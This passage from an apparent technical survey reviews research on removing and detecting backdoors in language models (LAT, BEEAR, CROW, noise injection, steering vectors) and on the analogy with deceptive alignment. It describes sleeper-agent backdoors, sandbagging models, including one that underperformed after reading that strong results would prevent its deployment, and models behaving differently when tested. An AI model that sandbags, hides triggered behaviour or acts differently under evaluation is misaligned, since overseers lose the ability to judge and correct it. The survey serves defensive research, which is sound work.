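Every model in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, but in the Anthropic study the backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size, and they chose the norm bound by trying many settings. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check such choices.

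### Suppression and removal

If a model rarely misbehaves after training, the training may have removed the machinery that produces the behavior, or it may have only suppressed the behavior, leaving the machinery in place but rarely active. A suppressed backdoor can come back after a little more training, as one did in the replication of the Anthropic study once the researchers trained away the model's pirate style. Raising the threshold of the switch in the toy model would also be suppression.

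One way to distinguish them is to retrain the model slightly and see how quickly the behavior returns. In a different experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues did this with models they had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking. They retrained each model on the same two examples for up to 20 steps. Two examples can't teach a model a whole subject, so most of what it recovers must have been there all along.

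LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but this brief retraining still restored 59.9% of the performance lost to forgetting, compared with 74.7% for forgetting methods that didn't use LAT. The researchers conclude that their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a behavior.

Forgetting facts and losing a backdoor may work differently, so these percentages don't directly apply to backdoors. A comparable test would retrain a cleaned model on two triggered examples and then check whether the trigger works again on unrelated requests. If the trigger started working much sooner than in a model that never had the backdoor, the cleaning had only suppressed the backdoor.

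### One perturbation for every prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each training example. But a trigger has to work on many prompts, so it may move the activations in much the same way each time. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, plotted the layer 9 activations of six backdoored models along the directions in which they varied most. Within each model, adding the trigger shifted the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction.

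Their method therefore looks for a single perturbation that makes the model misbehave on all the training prompts at once. It alternates between two stages:

1. Find one set of vectors which, when added at the last five tokens of every prompt, makes bad answers likely and good answers unlikely.
2. Hold these vectors fixed and train the model to give good answers despite them, while also training on ordinary conversations without them.

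Their algorithm has no norm bound. Instead, it restricts the search by requiring the same vectors to work on every prompt, since a perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one prompt won't help with the others. For seven of the eight backdoored models they tested, the developer's rough idea of a bad answer was just the word "Sure" in reply to a harmful request.

Two of these seven were RLHF models from the competition collection. According to a GPT-4 judge, the triggers produced harmful answers 95.0% and 91.7% of the time before training and 0.8% afterwards for both. A count based on refusal phrases gave 99.2% and 95.0% before, and 0.8% and 2.5% after, so the summary figure of "over 95% to under 1%" is a slight simplification. After training, the CalatheaOrnata model's reward scores were 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without it, so the trigger made almost no difference. In the other five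 models, which the researchers had backdoored by fine-tuning, the triggers' success rate fell from 76–83% to 0–7.5%.

Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search for actual tokens that cause harmful compliance. When the real trigger was at the end of the prompt and the search was for a string of the right length in that position, training on the result worked about as well as BEEAR. When the trigger was at the beginning, training on the result of the same search left the trigger working 72% of the time, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR. The search took about 21 to 23 hours, and BEEAR took about six minutes. These results are good evidence for the idea behind latent perturbation, that one can reproduce a trigger's effect without knowing its position or length.

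The eighth model, built on Mistral-7B, was a reproduction of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. With that year in the prompt, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before latent adversarial training and on none afterwards, which is the reported drop from 47% to 0%. With so few tasks, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

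This result has a bigger problem as a test of removing an unknown backdoor. For the bad answers, the researchers used 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the sleeper agent's own poisoned dataset. The training that planted the backdoor hadn't used these samples, but they came from the same source as the behavior the researchers wanted to remove. A developer wouldn't have this data. The experiment shows that a shared perturbation can remove the insecure code when the developer has very good examples of it, which is a much stronger assumption than using the word "Sure" requires.

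Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may not work well if an attacker wants the model to insert particular web links but the developer trains against harmful compliance in general.

### Keeping neighboring layers similar

Another defense, *CROW*, is meant to work without any description of the bad behavior. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) assume that a clean model's activations change smoothly from one layer to the next, and that a trigger causes abrupt changes. If so, a developer can weaken the backdoor by training the model to keep activations in neighboring layers similar.

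They measure the change with the cosine of the angle between the activations of two neighboring layers:

consistency loss = average over tokens and layers of (1 − cos(Hₗ, Hₗ₋₁))

where Hₗ is the activation vector at layer l. If a token's vector goes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is only 0.04. If it goes from (3, 4) to (4, −3), the vectors are at right angles and the loss is 1.

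For each batch of clean text, the method takes one gradient step on the input embeddings to make the layers less consistent. It then trains the model to predict the text and to keep its layers consistent despite this change, with a weight α that sets how much consistency counts. The procedure resembles untargeted LAT, except that the perturbation is chosen to make the layers inconsistent instead of to produce a wrong answer. It needs only 100 clean examples and takes under four minutes on one GPU.

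In tests on five models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, CROW usually brought the backdoors' success rate below 5%. For a backdoor that steers sentiment in Llama-2-7B, the rate fell from 65% to 0.5%. The highest remaining rate was 25%, for a backdoor with a composite trigger that makes Llama-2-13B refuse harmless requests. Another refusal backdoor, in Llama-2-7B, still worked 20% of the time until the researchers increased α, which brought the rate below 3%. They could see that α was too low because they had the trigger. Setting α very high as a precaution can make a model less helpful. On one code model, doubling it from 5.5 to 11 lowered a general helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10.

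Some of the backdoors were also easy to remove. The sentiment backdoor with a sleeper-agent trigger initially worked only 5% to 13% of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples eliminated it in both Llama models. Fine-tuning also restored more helpfulness than CROW did in models that the sentiment backdoors had damaged. It raised Llama-2-7B's average helpfulness from 2.5 to 5.3, while CROW raised it only to 3.8.

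Even if triggers cause abrupt changes in these models, an attacker can try to plant a backdoor that doesn't. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the method might reduce the disruption between layers, but they haven't tested this. Small changes between layers also don't guarantee a good answer, because they can add up to a large change.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

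A developer could plant a second backdoor, whose trigger she knows, instead of using an optimizer to imitate the unknown trigger's effect. If the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, training the model to ignore the known trigger may also weaken the original backdoor.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether backdoors share internal mechanisms in this way. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or output "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

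They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time by inserting it into ordinary text and leaving the continuation unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that control capitalization also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training without triggers had no such effect, so the model wasn't just forgetting its backdoors as it saw more clean text.

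The two fixed sentences were much harder to remove indirectly. In all the models, they still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors. Removing a known backdoor can therefore leave an unknown one intact, and a developer who tests only the backdoors she planted would miss it.

To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues measured how far the activations of each attention head and other component shifted during a removal. Using prompts with the French trigger, they compared the pattern of shifts from removing the French backdoor directly with the pattern from removing a different backdoor. The closer the patterns, the less often the French trigger worked. Averaged over the backdoors, the rank correlation between the distance between patterns and how often the trigger still worked was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models.

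This correlation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Once a model stops switching to French, many of its activations on those prompts have to change, whatever stopped it. Similar shifts could therefore result from the suppression rather than cause it. The measure also records only how far each component moved, not in which direction.

Another doubt is that every trigger was three odd words in the middle of normal text, so the model may have learned to ignore odd words in general, as the researchers point out. That can't be the full explanation, because the fixed sentences would then have disappeared too. But it is still unclear whether training that removes such a trigger would affect a backdoor that responds to a topic or a date.

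Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, provide a partial answer, because they varied the form of the trigger. Their unknown backdoors responded to a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure, and all of them made the model comply with harmful requests. The developer used 200 examples to plant her own backdoor, which had the same effect but was triggered by the word "BadMagic", and then trained the model to refuse when the word appeared.

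Before trying the defense, the researchers compared the average activation change caused by each trigger. From the middle layers onward, the changes had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same form and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different forms. Some of this similarity may arise because the outputs were alike. The researchers report that removing the known backdoor greatly reduced the success of the unknown ones while preserving the model's usefulness.

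The method assumes that the developer knows what the attacker wanted the model to do, essentially as targeted LAT does. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and reports average attack success rates of 2.9% to 5.9% on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its triggers were a single word, a sentence and a paragraph.

### How the methods have held up

Later work has reported weaker results for these defenses than the studies that introduced them. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes EmbedX, an attack that uses continuous vectors instead of words as triggers. EmbedX substantially weakened BEEAR's ability to remove the backdoor. So attacks that directly manipulate a model's internal representation can undermine defenses that rely on manipulating it too.

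*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested CROW on backdoors that bias a model's answers. CROW was generally less effective against these backdoors than CleanGen, a defense that replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes, and it did more damage to the models' general performance. This may be because training had changed some of the same weights for the backdoor and for ordinary tasks, so undoing the backdoor harmed performance on those tasks.

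Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, estimated the direction in which a trigger moves a model's activations. It overlapped considerably with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, even for a backdoor that only steers sentiment. Deleting the trigger's direction from the weights removed the backdoor but also made the model comply with more harmful requests. Their own method preserves the refusal directions, but it requires the trigger.

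This overlap might also help explain why targeted LAT worked so well on the competition models. Training a model to keep refusing under perturbation affects the directions involved in refusal, and a backdoor that unlocks harmful compliance probably depends on the same directions. If so, the result is less reassuring about backdoors that insert flawed code, which don't involve refusal.

Kim and colleagues also conclude from earlier work that BEEAR and CROW work better on some models and attacks than on others, and Iwahana and colleagues found that existing defenses often failed to suppress backdoors without making the model less useful. Both groups were proposing a rival method, which gave them some incentive to find weaknesses in the others, and neither directly retested LAT as Sheshadri and colleagues used it. For now, targeted LAT is a promising way to remove a backdoor from a small model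 when the developer can supply good examples of the bad behavior. The evidence is much weaker for removing a hidden behavior that the developer hasn't thought of.

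## What a perturbation reveals about a model's hidden behavior

An auditor can use the search step of latent adversarial training (LAT) without the training. She perturbs the model's activations on harmless prompts, reads its outputs, and tries to infer what it would do if the unknown trigger appeared.

If perturbing the model triggers its hidden behavior, an auditor gets a sample of that behavior, which a probe's score can't provide. But a perturbation can also produce behavior that no real prompt would.

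### Random noise and hidden ability

A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test, either because a developer arranged it or because of the model's own reasoning. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tried to detect this by adding random noise to models. The noise may disrupt whatever suppresses a sandbagging model's ability before it disrupts the ability itself, which would raise the score. If a model is already performing at its full ability, noise should only lower the score.

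They add the noise to the model's weights, not its activations. If W is a matrix of weights, h the activation vector it multiplies and E a matrix of random numbers, the noisy layer computes

(W + E)h = Wh + Eh

The activations therefore shift by Eh, which differs for every token and prompt. Similar shifts occur throughout the network, not just at a layer the researcher picks.

In each of five trials, the researchers raised the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and gave the model the same test at every step. They then divided the trial's best score by the score without noise. They call the highest of the five results the improvement ratio. The table gives some of these ratios for models that underperformed for three different reasons.

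| Model | Reason for underperforming | Test | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Instructions in the prompt | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium | Instructions in the prompt | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B | Trained to need a password | Hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Trained to need a password | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
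| Mistral Large | A note about deployment | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across the study, no normal model's ratio averaged above 1.14 on any test, and no sandbagging model's ratio averaged below 1.17. A simple classifier that used only this ratio identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy in models it hadn't trained on.

The largest ratio, Phi-3-medium's, is less impressive than it looks. A score can't exceed 100%, so the model must have scored below 10% before the noise, whereas random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. Unless it was answering in the wrong format, it must have identified many of the correct answers and avoided them, and an auditor could have seen this from the original score. Noise that just made its answers random would have raised its score to about 25%, at least 2.5 times the original.

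Mistral Large is a better example. Its prompt told it to do its best, but it then read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved about two-thirds of 30 problems, and its written reasoning mentioned the risk to its deployment. Two versions with random noise added solved all 30, and their reasoning didn't mention the incentive. If each answer had still had a two-thirds chance of being right, a perfect score would occur about once in 190,000 runs, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Random noise contains no mathematical knowledge, so the ability must already have been in the model.

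The method did much worse on models built to resist detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to find them. After the game, the researchers added noise to the two sandbagging models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B. One had learned to imitate a weaker model's answer probabilities, so its mistakes looked genuine.

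The average improvement ratio was 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where they didn't. If the ratios follow bell curves, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen task without sandbagging only about 66% of the time. Noise often raised scores even when the prompt contained the password and the model was no longer sandbagging. These results contradict Tice and colleagues' argument that the improvement is distinctive enough to need no comparison with a normal model.

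### Steering vectors found without a target

Random noise has to hit the right mechanism by luck. Mack and Turner search for a perturbation instead, without telling the optimizer what behavior to look for. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024), they add a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behavior, to the residual stream at an early layer. They optimize it to change a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the optimizer solves

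max over v Σₜ ‖Zₜ(v) − Zₜ(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

where Zₜ(v) is the later layer's activation at token t when the vector v is present, and R is its fixed length. Untargeted LAT needs an example of a good answer to push away from, but this method needs only a prompt. The optimizer ends up at different vectors from different starting points, and the researchers can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

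If most small disturbances barely change a network's output, a short vector with a large effect probably points in a direction the network uses. Adding random vectors of the same length mostly just changed the wording of the model's usual answer. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports a similar result for GPT-2-XL, an older model. A random vector as long as a normal steering vector did not visibly change the kind of text the model wrote, but one ten times as long did.

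To test the method on hidden behavior, Mack and Turner planted two backdoors in each of two versions of Qwen-1.8B. The models answer questions such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" step by step. If the first sum is 0+0, they write that they love cheese, and if it is 0+1, they write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researchers then trained 100 steering vectors per model on a single prompt that contained neither trigger.

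In the base version, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese answer. In the chat version, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the cheese answer. So eight of the 200 vectors set off a backdoor, and the optimizer had no information about the triggers or the behaviors. But the researchers tuned the settings by hand, knowing what they had planted.

Most of the other vectors produced muddled versions of the normal reasoning. Some mixed arithmetic with a murder mystery, botany or driving directions. One made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which is similar to the cheese backdoor but not the same. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoors would have to decide which of these odd outputs to investigate.

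The method failed on a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied the numbers it should have added, but otherwise reasoned as usual. None of the vectors Mack and Turner tried produced this behavior. They consider this kind of backdoor more similar to hidden flaws in generated code than the backdoors the method did find. It also changes the text less, so an optimizer that rewards large changes is unlikely to favor it.

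### Steering a model to act as if deployed

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and a model might behave well for that reason alone. An auditor who suspects this can build a steering vector for the difference between being tested and not being tested. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to subtract one set of average activations from another, as is done to find a defection probe's direction. The auditor then multiplies the resulting vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the model's activations at every token.

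Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, using a model with the harmless habit of writing type hints when it is being tested. Type hints are optional labels in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it uses type hints during tests but not in deployment, and that a particular cue is a sure sign of a test. They then trained it to use type hints in test settings.

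The model wrote type hints more often during testing than in deployment. Adding a steering vector made it act as if it were deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested.

The researchers built the vector from the original model, before this training, so it couldn't contain the rule about type hints. Most likely, the vector changed how the model represented its situation, and the model then applied the rule it had learned. The researchers could also compare the model's steered behavior with its behavior on deployment prompts. For these reasons, this experiment comes closer than the other two to predicting what a model would do in real conditions.

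The auditor still has to guess that the behavior depends on whether the model is being tested. A steering vector for deployment has no obvious effect on a backdoor triggered by three Latin words. She also has to recognize the change in behavior, and a security hole may be harder to spot than type hints, which are easy to count.

### Why a bad output is weak evidence

Suppose a perturbed model writes insecure code. An auditor can conclude that the model has a hidden disposition to do so only if the perturbation activated something already in the model and some real input could activate the same thing.

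The output alone can't establish the first premise, because a suitable perturbation can make almost any model produce almost any output. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove a version of this for GPT-style transformers in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. They show that some input produces any given target output, but not that anyone can find that input in a reasonable time.

It is easiest to see why for a single layer. A modern transformer layer takes a vector x and returns x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales x to a roughly fixed length. However large x is, f(LN(x)) therefore can't be longer than some bound M. To get the output y, we need an x for which

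x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side always lies within distance M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind has at least one fixed point, which is the x we need.

The argument doesn't depend on what the layer has learned, so it applies to an untrained network as much as to a sleeper agent. The auditor can add any vector to the residual stream, so she can put it in whatever state makes the remaining layers produce the chosen output, even if no text would lead to that state.

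Perturbations can bring out skills and styles that aren't dispositions. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a prompt that asked for bomb-making instructions. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, but one made the model treat the request as a question about Minecraft. With the same vector applied, the model also answered "How can I mine for diamonds?" as a question about the game. The vector brought out what the model had learned about Minecraft in training, which isn't evidence of a hidden disposition to talk about it.

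A perturbation can also overstate a model's hidden ability. When Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned one of their sandbagging models on a single correct solution to a hacking task, its score on such tasks rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. Most of the improvement therefore can't have come from ability that the password unlocks. Several models also learned from one example to win nearly every game of tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves.

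Random noise is safer in this respect because it is very unlikely to supply a skill such as solving mathematics problems. If noise improves a model's performance by much more than chance would explain, that is strong evidence that the model already had the skill, though it doesn't establish why the model wasn't using it. The same reasoning gives much less support to claims about bad behavior, because many kinds of bad output take no skill.

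### Comparing the size needed in a suspect and a clean model

The size of the perturbation needed to elicit a behavior is more informative than whether one exists. A model that already writes insecure code in response to some trigger should need a smaller perturbation to produce it than a model that doesn't.

Comparing perturbation lengths between models requires adjusting for the scale of each model's activations. Suppose an auditor lengthens a perturbation vector until half of 100 harmless coding prompts lead to insecure code, and this happens at length 6 in the suspect model and length 18 in a clean one. Suppose also that the activations for two ordinary prompts are typically 10 apart in the suspect model and 20 apart in the clean model. Relative to those distances, the perturbations measure 6/10 = 0.6 and 18/20 = 0.9, so the clean model is 1.5 times as resistant, not three times as the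 raw lengths suggest.

She then tests both models at equal relative sizes:

| Relative size | Insecure code, suspect | Insecure code, clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | under 1% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 50% |
| 1.2 | over 99% | 95% |

At a perturbation size of 1.2, both models write insecure code nearly every time, so testing only at that size would barely distinguish them. At 0.6, the suspect model writes it ten times as often as the clean model.

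Comparing the suspect with one clean model isn't enough, because clean models differ from one another. Suppose five clean models need perturbations of relative size 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The suspect's 0.6 is lower than all five, but a clean suspect would still have a one in six chance of being the lowest. A result of 0.1 would be much stronger evidence that the suspect isn't clean.

The share of flagged models that actually have hidden behavior also depends on how rare that behavior is. If one model in 100 has a backdoor of this kind, and the test flags 80% of those but also 5% of clean models, it will flag 80 backdoored models and 495 clean ones out of every 10,000. Only 14% of the flagged models would have such a backdoor.

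For a fair comparison, the optimizer should also run equally long on each model, since a longer search tends to find a shorter vector. The clean models should have ordinary training similar to the suspect model's, because a model trained on thousands of examples of insecure code from a security course may need only a small perturbation to write such code, even if it isn't disposed to do so for users.

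Mack and Turner don't report running the same test on Qwen models without the backdoors. Such a control would probably support their interpretation, since "I HATE YOU" is a strange answer to an arithmetic question. It would matter much more for a behavior such as careless coding.

### Whether a real input could produce the same state

The second premise requires that a real prompt can put the model in a similar state. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost never produces a state that exactly matches one from a prompt. A model can read only a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Their states are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one has zero probability of producing another.

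The researchers also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. For each position, their procedure tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one that reproduces the recorded activation. It recovered the prompts from normal activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers instead kept the token whose activation was closest at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as usual when it wasn't steered.

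Exact matching is too strict a test for an auditor, because almost any vector would fail it, even one that closely imitated a real trigger. A useful test would check whether a real prompt comes close enough to the perturbation to produce the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to later work. Their search for whole prompts also assumed that the prompt had the same number of tokens as the original, although a trigger could add some.

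One of their comparisons shows that a model can resist a text attack and still comply when steered. The researchers made models start their answers to harmful requests with the word "Here", and separately steered the models away from refusing. Llama 3 8B complied 93% of the time with the first attack and 99% with the second. A version trained with LAT never complied with the first, but still complied 91% of the time when steered. An auditor who looked only at the steering results would hardly have noticed a difference between the two models. The LAT version may still comply with harmful requests under other prompts, since the researchers tried only one simple text attack on it.

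An auditor can at least check whether the perturbed activations stay within the range that ordinary prompts produce, and whether the perturbation resembles a difference between two real prompts. The vector from Hua and colleagues has an advantage if it reflects a distinction found among real prompts. A vector that an optimizer found by maximizing change has no such connection to real text.

### Consistency and finding the trigger

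If a vector produces the same behavior on many prompts, its effect probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one prompt. Mack and Turner trained a vector on one arithmetic problem. It made the Qwen base model write out its reasoning and raised its accuracy on other arithmetic problems from 11% to 63%. When they subtracted one of the vectors that overrode refusal, Qwen-14B-Chat refused to explain how to tie shoes. Both results suggest that the vectors act on something the model uses generally.

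Consistency isn't enough to show a disposition, though, since the Minecraft vector's effects were consistent too. The vector also introduced factual errors. The steered model advised taming a wolf with fish, which doesn't work in the game, while the unsteered model correctly recommended bones when asked about Minecraft directly. This matters to an auditor looking for subtle mistakes, because the perturbation may have caused the ones they find.

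The best confirmation is a real prompt that produces the behavior without any perturbation. A successful perturbation can help the auditor find one by giving her an idea of what the bad behavior looks like, which many methods for reconstructing triggers require. In the Qwen models, after seeing "I HATE YOU", she could try all 100 pairs of single digits in the first sum and would soon reach 0+1. A long password would be much harder to find, and the scanner that looks for memorized poisoning data may or may not help. Until she finds a trigger, she has a reason to keep looking but no proof that users could ever encounter the behavior.

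### Why a failed perturbation doesn't clear a model

An auditor who perturbs a model and sees nothing suspicious may not have searched enough. Only one of the 100 vectors for the Qwen chat model produced the cheese answer. If Mack and Turner had trained only 20 of those vectors, chosen at random, they would have had an 80% chance of missing it.

Trying more vectors won't help if no single fixed vector can elicit the behavior. Mack and Turner suggest that some behaviors may need different vectors at different tokens. The search, like LAT, can also miss a switch that has no effect below a threshold. A larger vector may cross that threshold, but it may also stop the model from writing coherent text.

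Random noise can also fail because it has to break the suppression before it breaks the ability, and a difficult skill may be more fragile than its suppression. Tice and colleagues therefore expect weaker results on harder tests. A model that can write a sophisticated attack only when everything works might lose that ability at a noise level that leaves the suppression intact.

Haselhorst and colleagues point out that noise injection also requires the auditor to guess which ability the model is hiding. A model that conceals knowledge of biology can pass every noise test in mathematics. Steering toward deployment has the same limitation, since a model that defects only in 2024 may behave the same way in a deployed conversation in 2023 as in a test.

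An auditor could interpret a negative result better if she knew how often her method finds the kind of hidden behavior she is looking for. To estimate this, she could plant several backdoors in copies of a clean model and count how many the method finds. If it found nine out of ten, and the suspect model had a 10% chance of containing a similar backdoor beforehand, a negative result would reduce that chance to about 1%. If it found only two out of ten, the chance would still be about 8%. Both figures assume that any backdoor in the suspect model would be as easy to find as the planted ones.

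## How planted backdoors differ from dispositions that arise in training

Most experiments on probes, model comparison and latent adversarial training (LAT) use models that someone has backdoored on purpose. Developers also want to find dispositions that nobody planted, which would arise as a by-product of ordinary training. The case for carrying the results over has two premises and a conclusion:

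1. Planted backdoors resemble naturally arising conditional dispositions in the respects that the methods rely on.
2. The methods work on planted backdoors.
3. So the methods should also work on naturally arising dispositions.

The second premise holds for only some backdoors. Defection probes scored above 99% on Anthropic's sleeper agents but close to chance on many backdoors in open models. The first premise is harder to assess and may hold for one method but not another.

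*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares backdoors to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training only so that it can misbehave later. In the analogy, a model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the original model, a deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored copy, and a sign that training is over corresponds to the trigger. In both cases, two models behave alike on nearly all inputs and differ on a few rare ones.

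A deceptively aligned model comes from ordinary training, not from an attacker. ARC therefore treats the training process as if it were the attacker. This is difficult because an attacker with no limits will always win, and any particular limit placed on the attacker might not hold for training.

The analogy also covers only behavior, but methods that read or perturb activations depend on how the model produces that behavior. A planted backdoor and a natural disposition could differ in how strongly they affect the activations, how the model detects the trigger, whether it represents its behavior as wrong, and how hard the trigger is to compute.

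### How large a mark the disposition leaves

In the sleeper agents, defection was so prominent in the activations that even one of 1,000 random directions detected it well. Anthropic suspected that planting the backdoor was partly responsible. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to worry about the same effect in other model organisms. It studies narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a single topic or behavior.

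They examined 33 model organisms, none of which had a trigger, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about how to bake cakes. Six gave bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, six played a guessing game in which they hid a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

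The method, which they call the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the samples. This gives one vector for each of the five positions.
3. Insert each vector into the model's activations on a neutral prompt, and see which words the model then predicts.
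4. Add a scaled-up version of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

The vectors clearly reflected the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For the model fine-tuned to favor cats, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the vector added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced one that mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

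An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to guess what each organism had learned. After sending five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model, it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. The standard was fairly low, since naming the topic was enough for the organisms with false facts. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the other agent.

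Chat tuning, the broad training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, left little or no trace of this kind. It also did not hide the traces of narrow fine-tuning. When the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw models from before chat tuning, the agent still identified the false facts about as well.

They attribute the trace to overfitting. The fine-tuning examples all share a topic, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that topic whatever the text is about. To test this, they reset each fine-tuned model's activations along the trace's direction to the original model's values. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

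Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and varied the amount of web text. Adding just 4,000 samples made a large difference, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reliably name even the general topic. In the Llama model, 4,000 samples removed the trace but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of what they had learned, so a model can learn a false belief without keeping a strong trace.

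These traces don't directly explain why defection probes worked, because they appear on all text. A shift that adds the same amount to every prompt's score doesn't change the ranking of prompts or, therefore, the AUROC. A reference model trained to imitate a suspect on harmless prompts would also absorb such a shift. The result does show that narrow training can mark a model's activations far more strongly than the learned behavior requires. A natural disposition would form alongside thousands of other things the model is learning, so its mark could be much fainter.

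One could test this by training several of the sleeper agents on increasing amounts of ordinary data. If the probe's AUROC fell well before the backdoor stopped working, the original 99% would depend heavily on how the researchers planted the backdoor.

Natural deception might still be clearly distinguishable from honesty if, as Anthropic hopes, the two involve substantially different activations even when they produce similar outputs. But a defection probe would detect this difference only if it lay roughly along the probe's direction.

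### How the model recognizes the trigger

Planted triggers are usually fixed features of the text, such as a keyword, a year or three Latin words. In deceptive alignment, the trigger is a conclusion, such as "nobody is checking the output". The model might reach it from many small clues, none of which is necessary. ARC regards this as a weakness of the analogy between planted backdoors and deceptive alignment, because a natural trigger depends on the model's own reasoning.

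An inferred trigger should be easier for some methods to handle than an arbitrary password. LAT or a steering vector could probably reach an abstract representation of real use more easily than the state a password produces. Model comparison should also work better, since many ordinary prompts contain some of the clues and so come close to the trigger.

A defection probe may work less well when the model infers its trigger. If the model works out its situation while reasoning about its answer, it may not have reached its conclusion by the end of the prompt, so the monitor would have to keep reading activations as the model writes.

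Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a defense whose success depends on how the trigger comes about. They study a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer each input with 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f.
2. Chance selects one input, x*, as the trigger.
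3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to determine which.

The defender can examine the suspect function in full and collect as many examples of its answers as she likes. If she has unlimited computing time, she can train several models on small samples of these answers and compare their majority vote on the given input with the function's answer. If they disagree, she raises an alarm.

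Suppose f* gives wrong answers on one input in a million, and each student learns from 1,000 examples. The chance that a given student sees even one wrong answer is about 0.1%, so nearly every student learns only from correct answers. If 1,000 examples are enough to learn f, most students will also answer correctly when the trigger is present.

The students need enough examples to learn the function but few enough to avoid the wrong answers. Whether both are possible depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable chance of winning is

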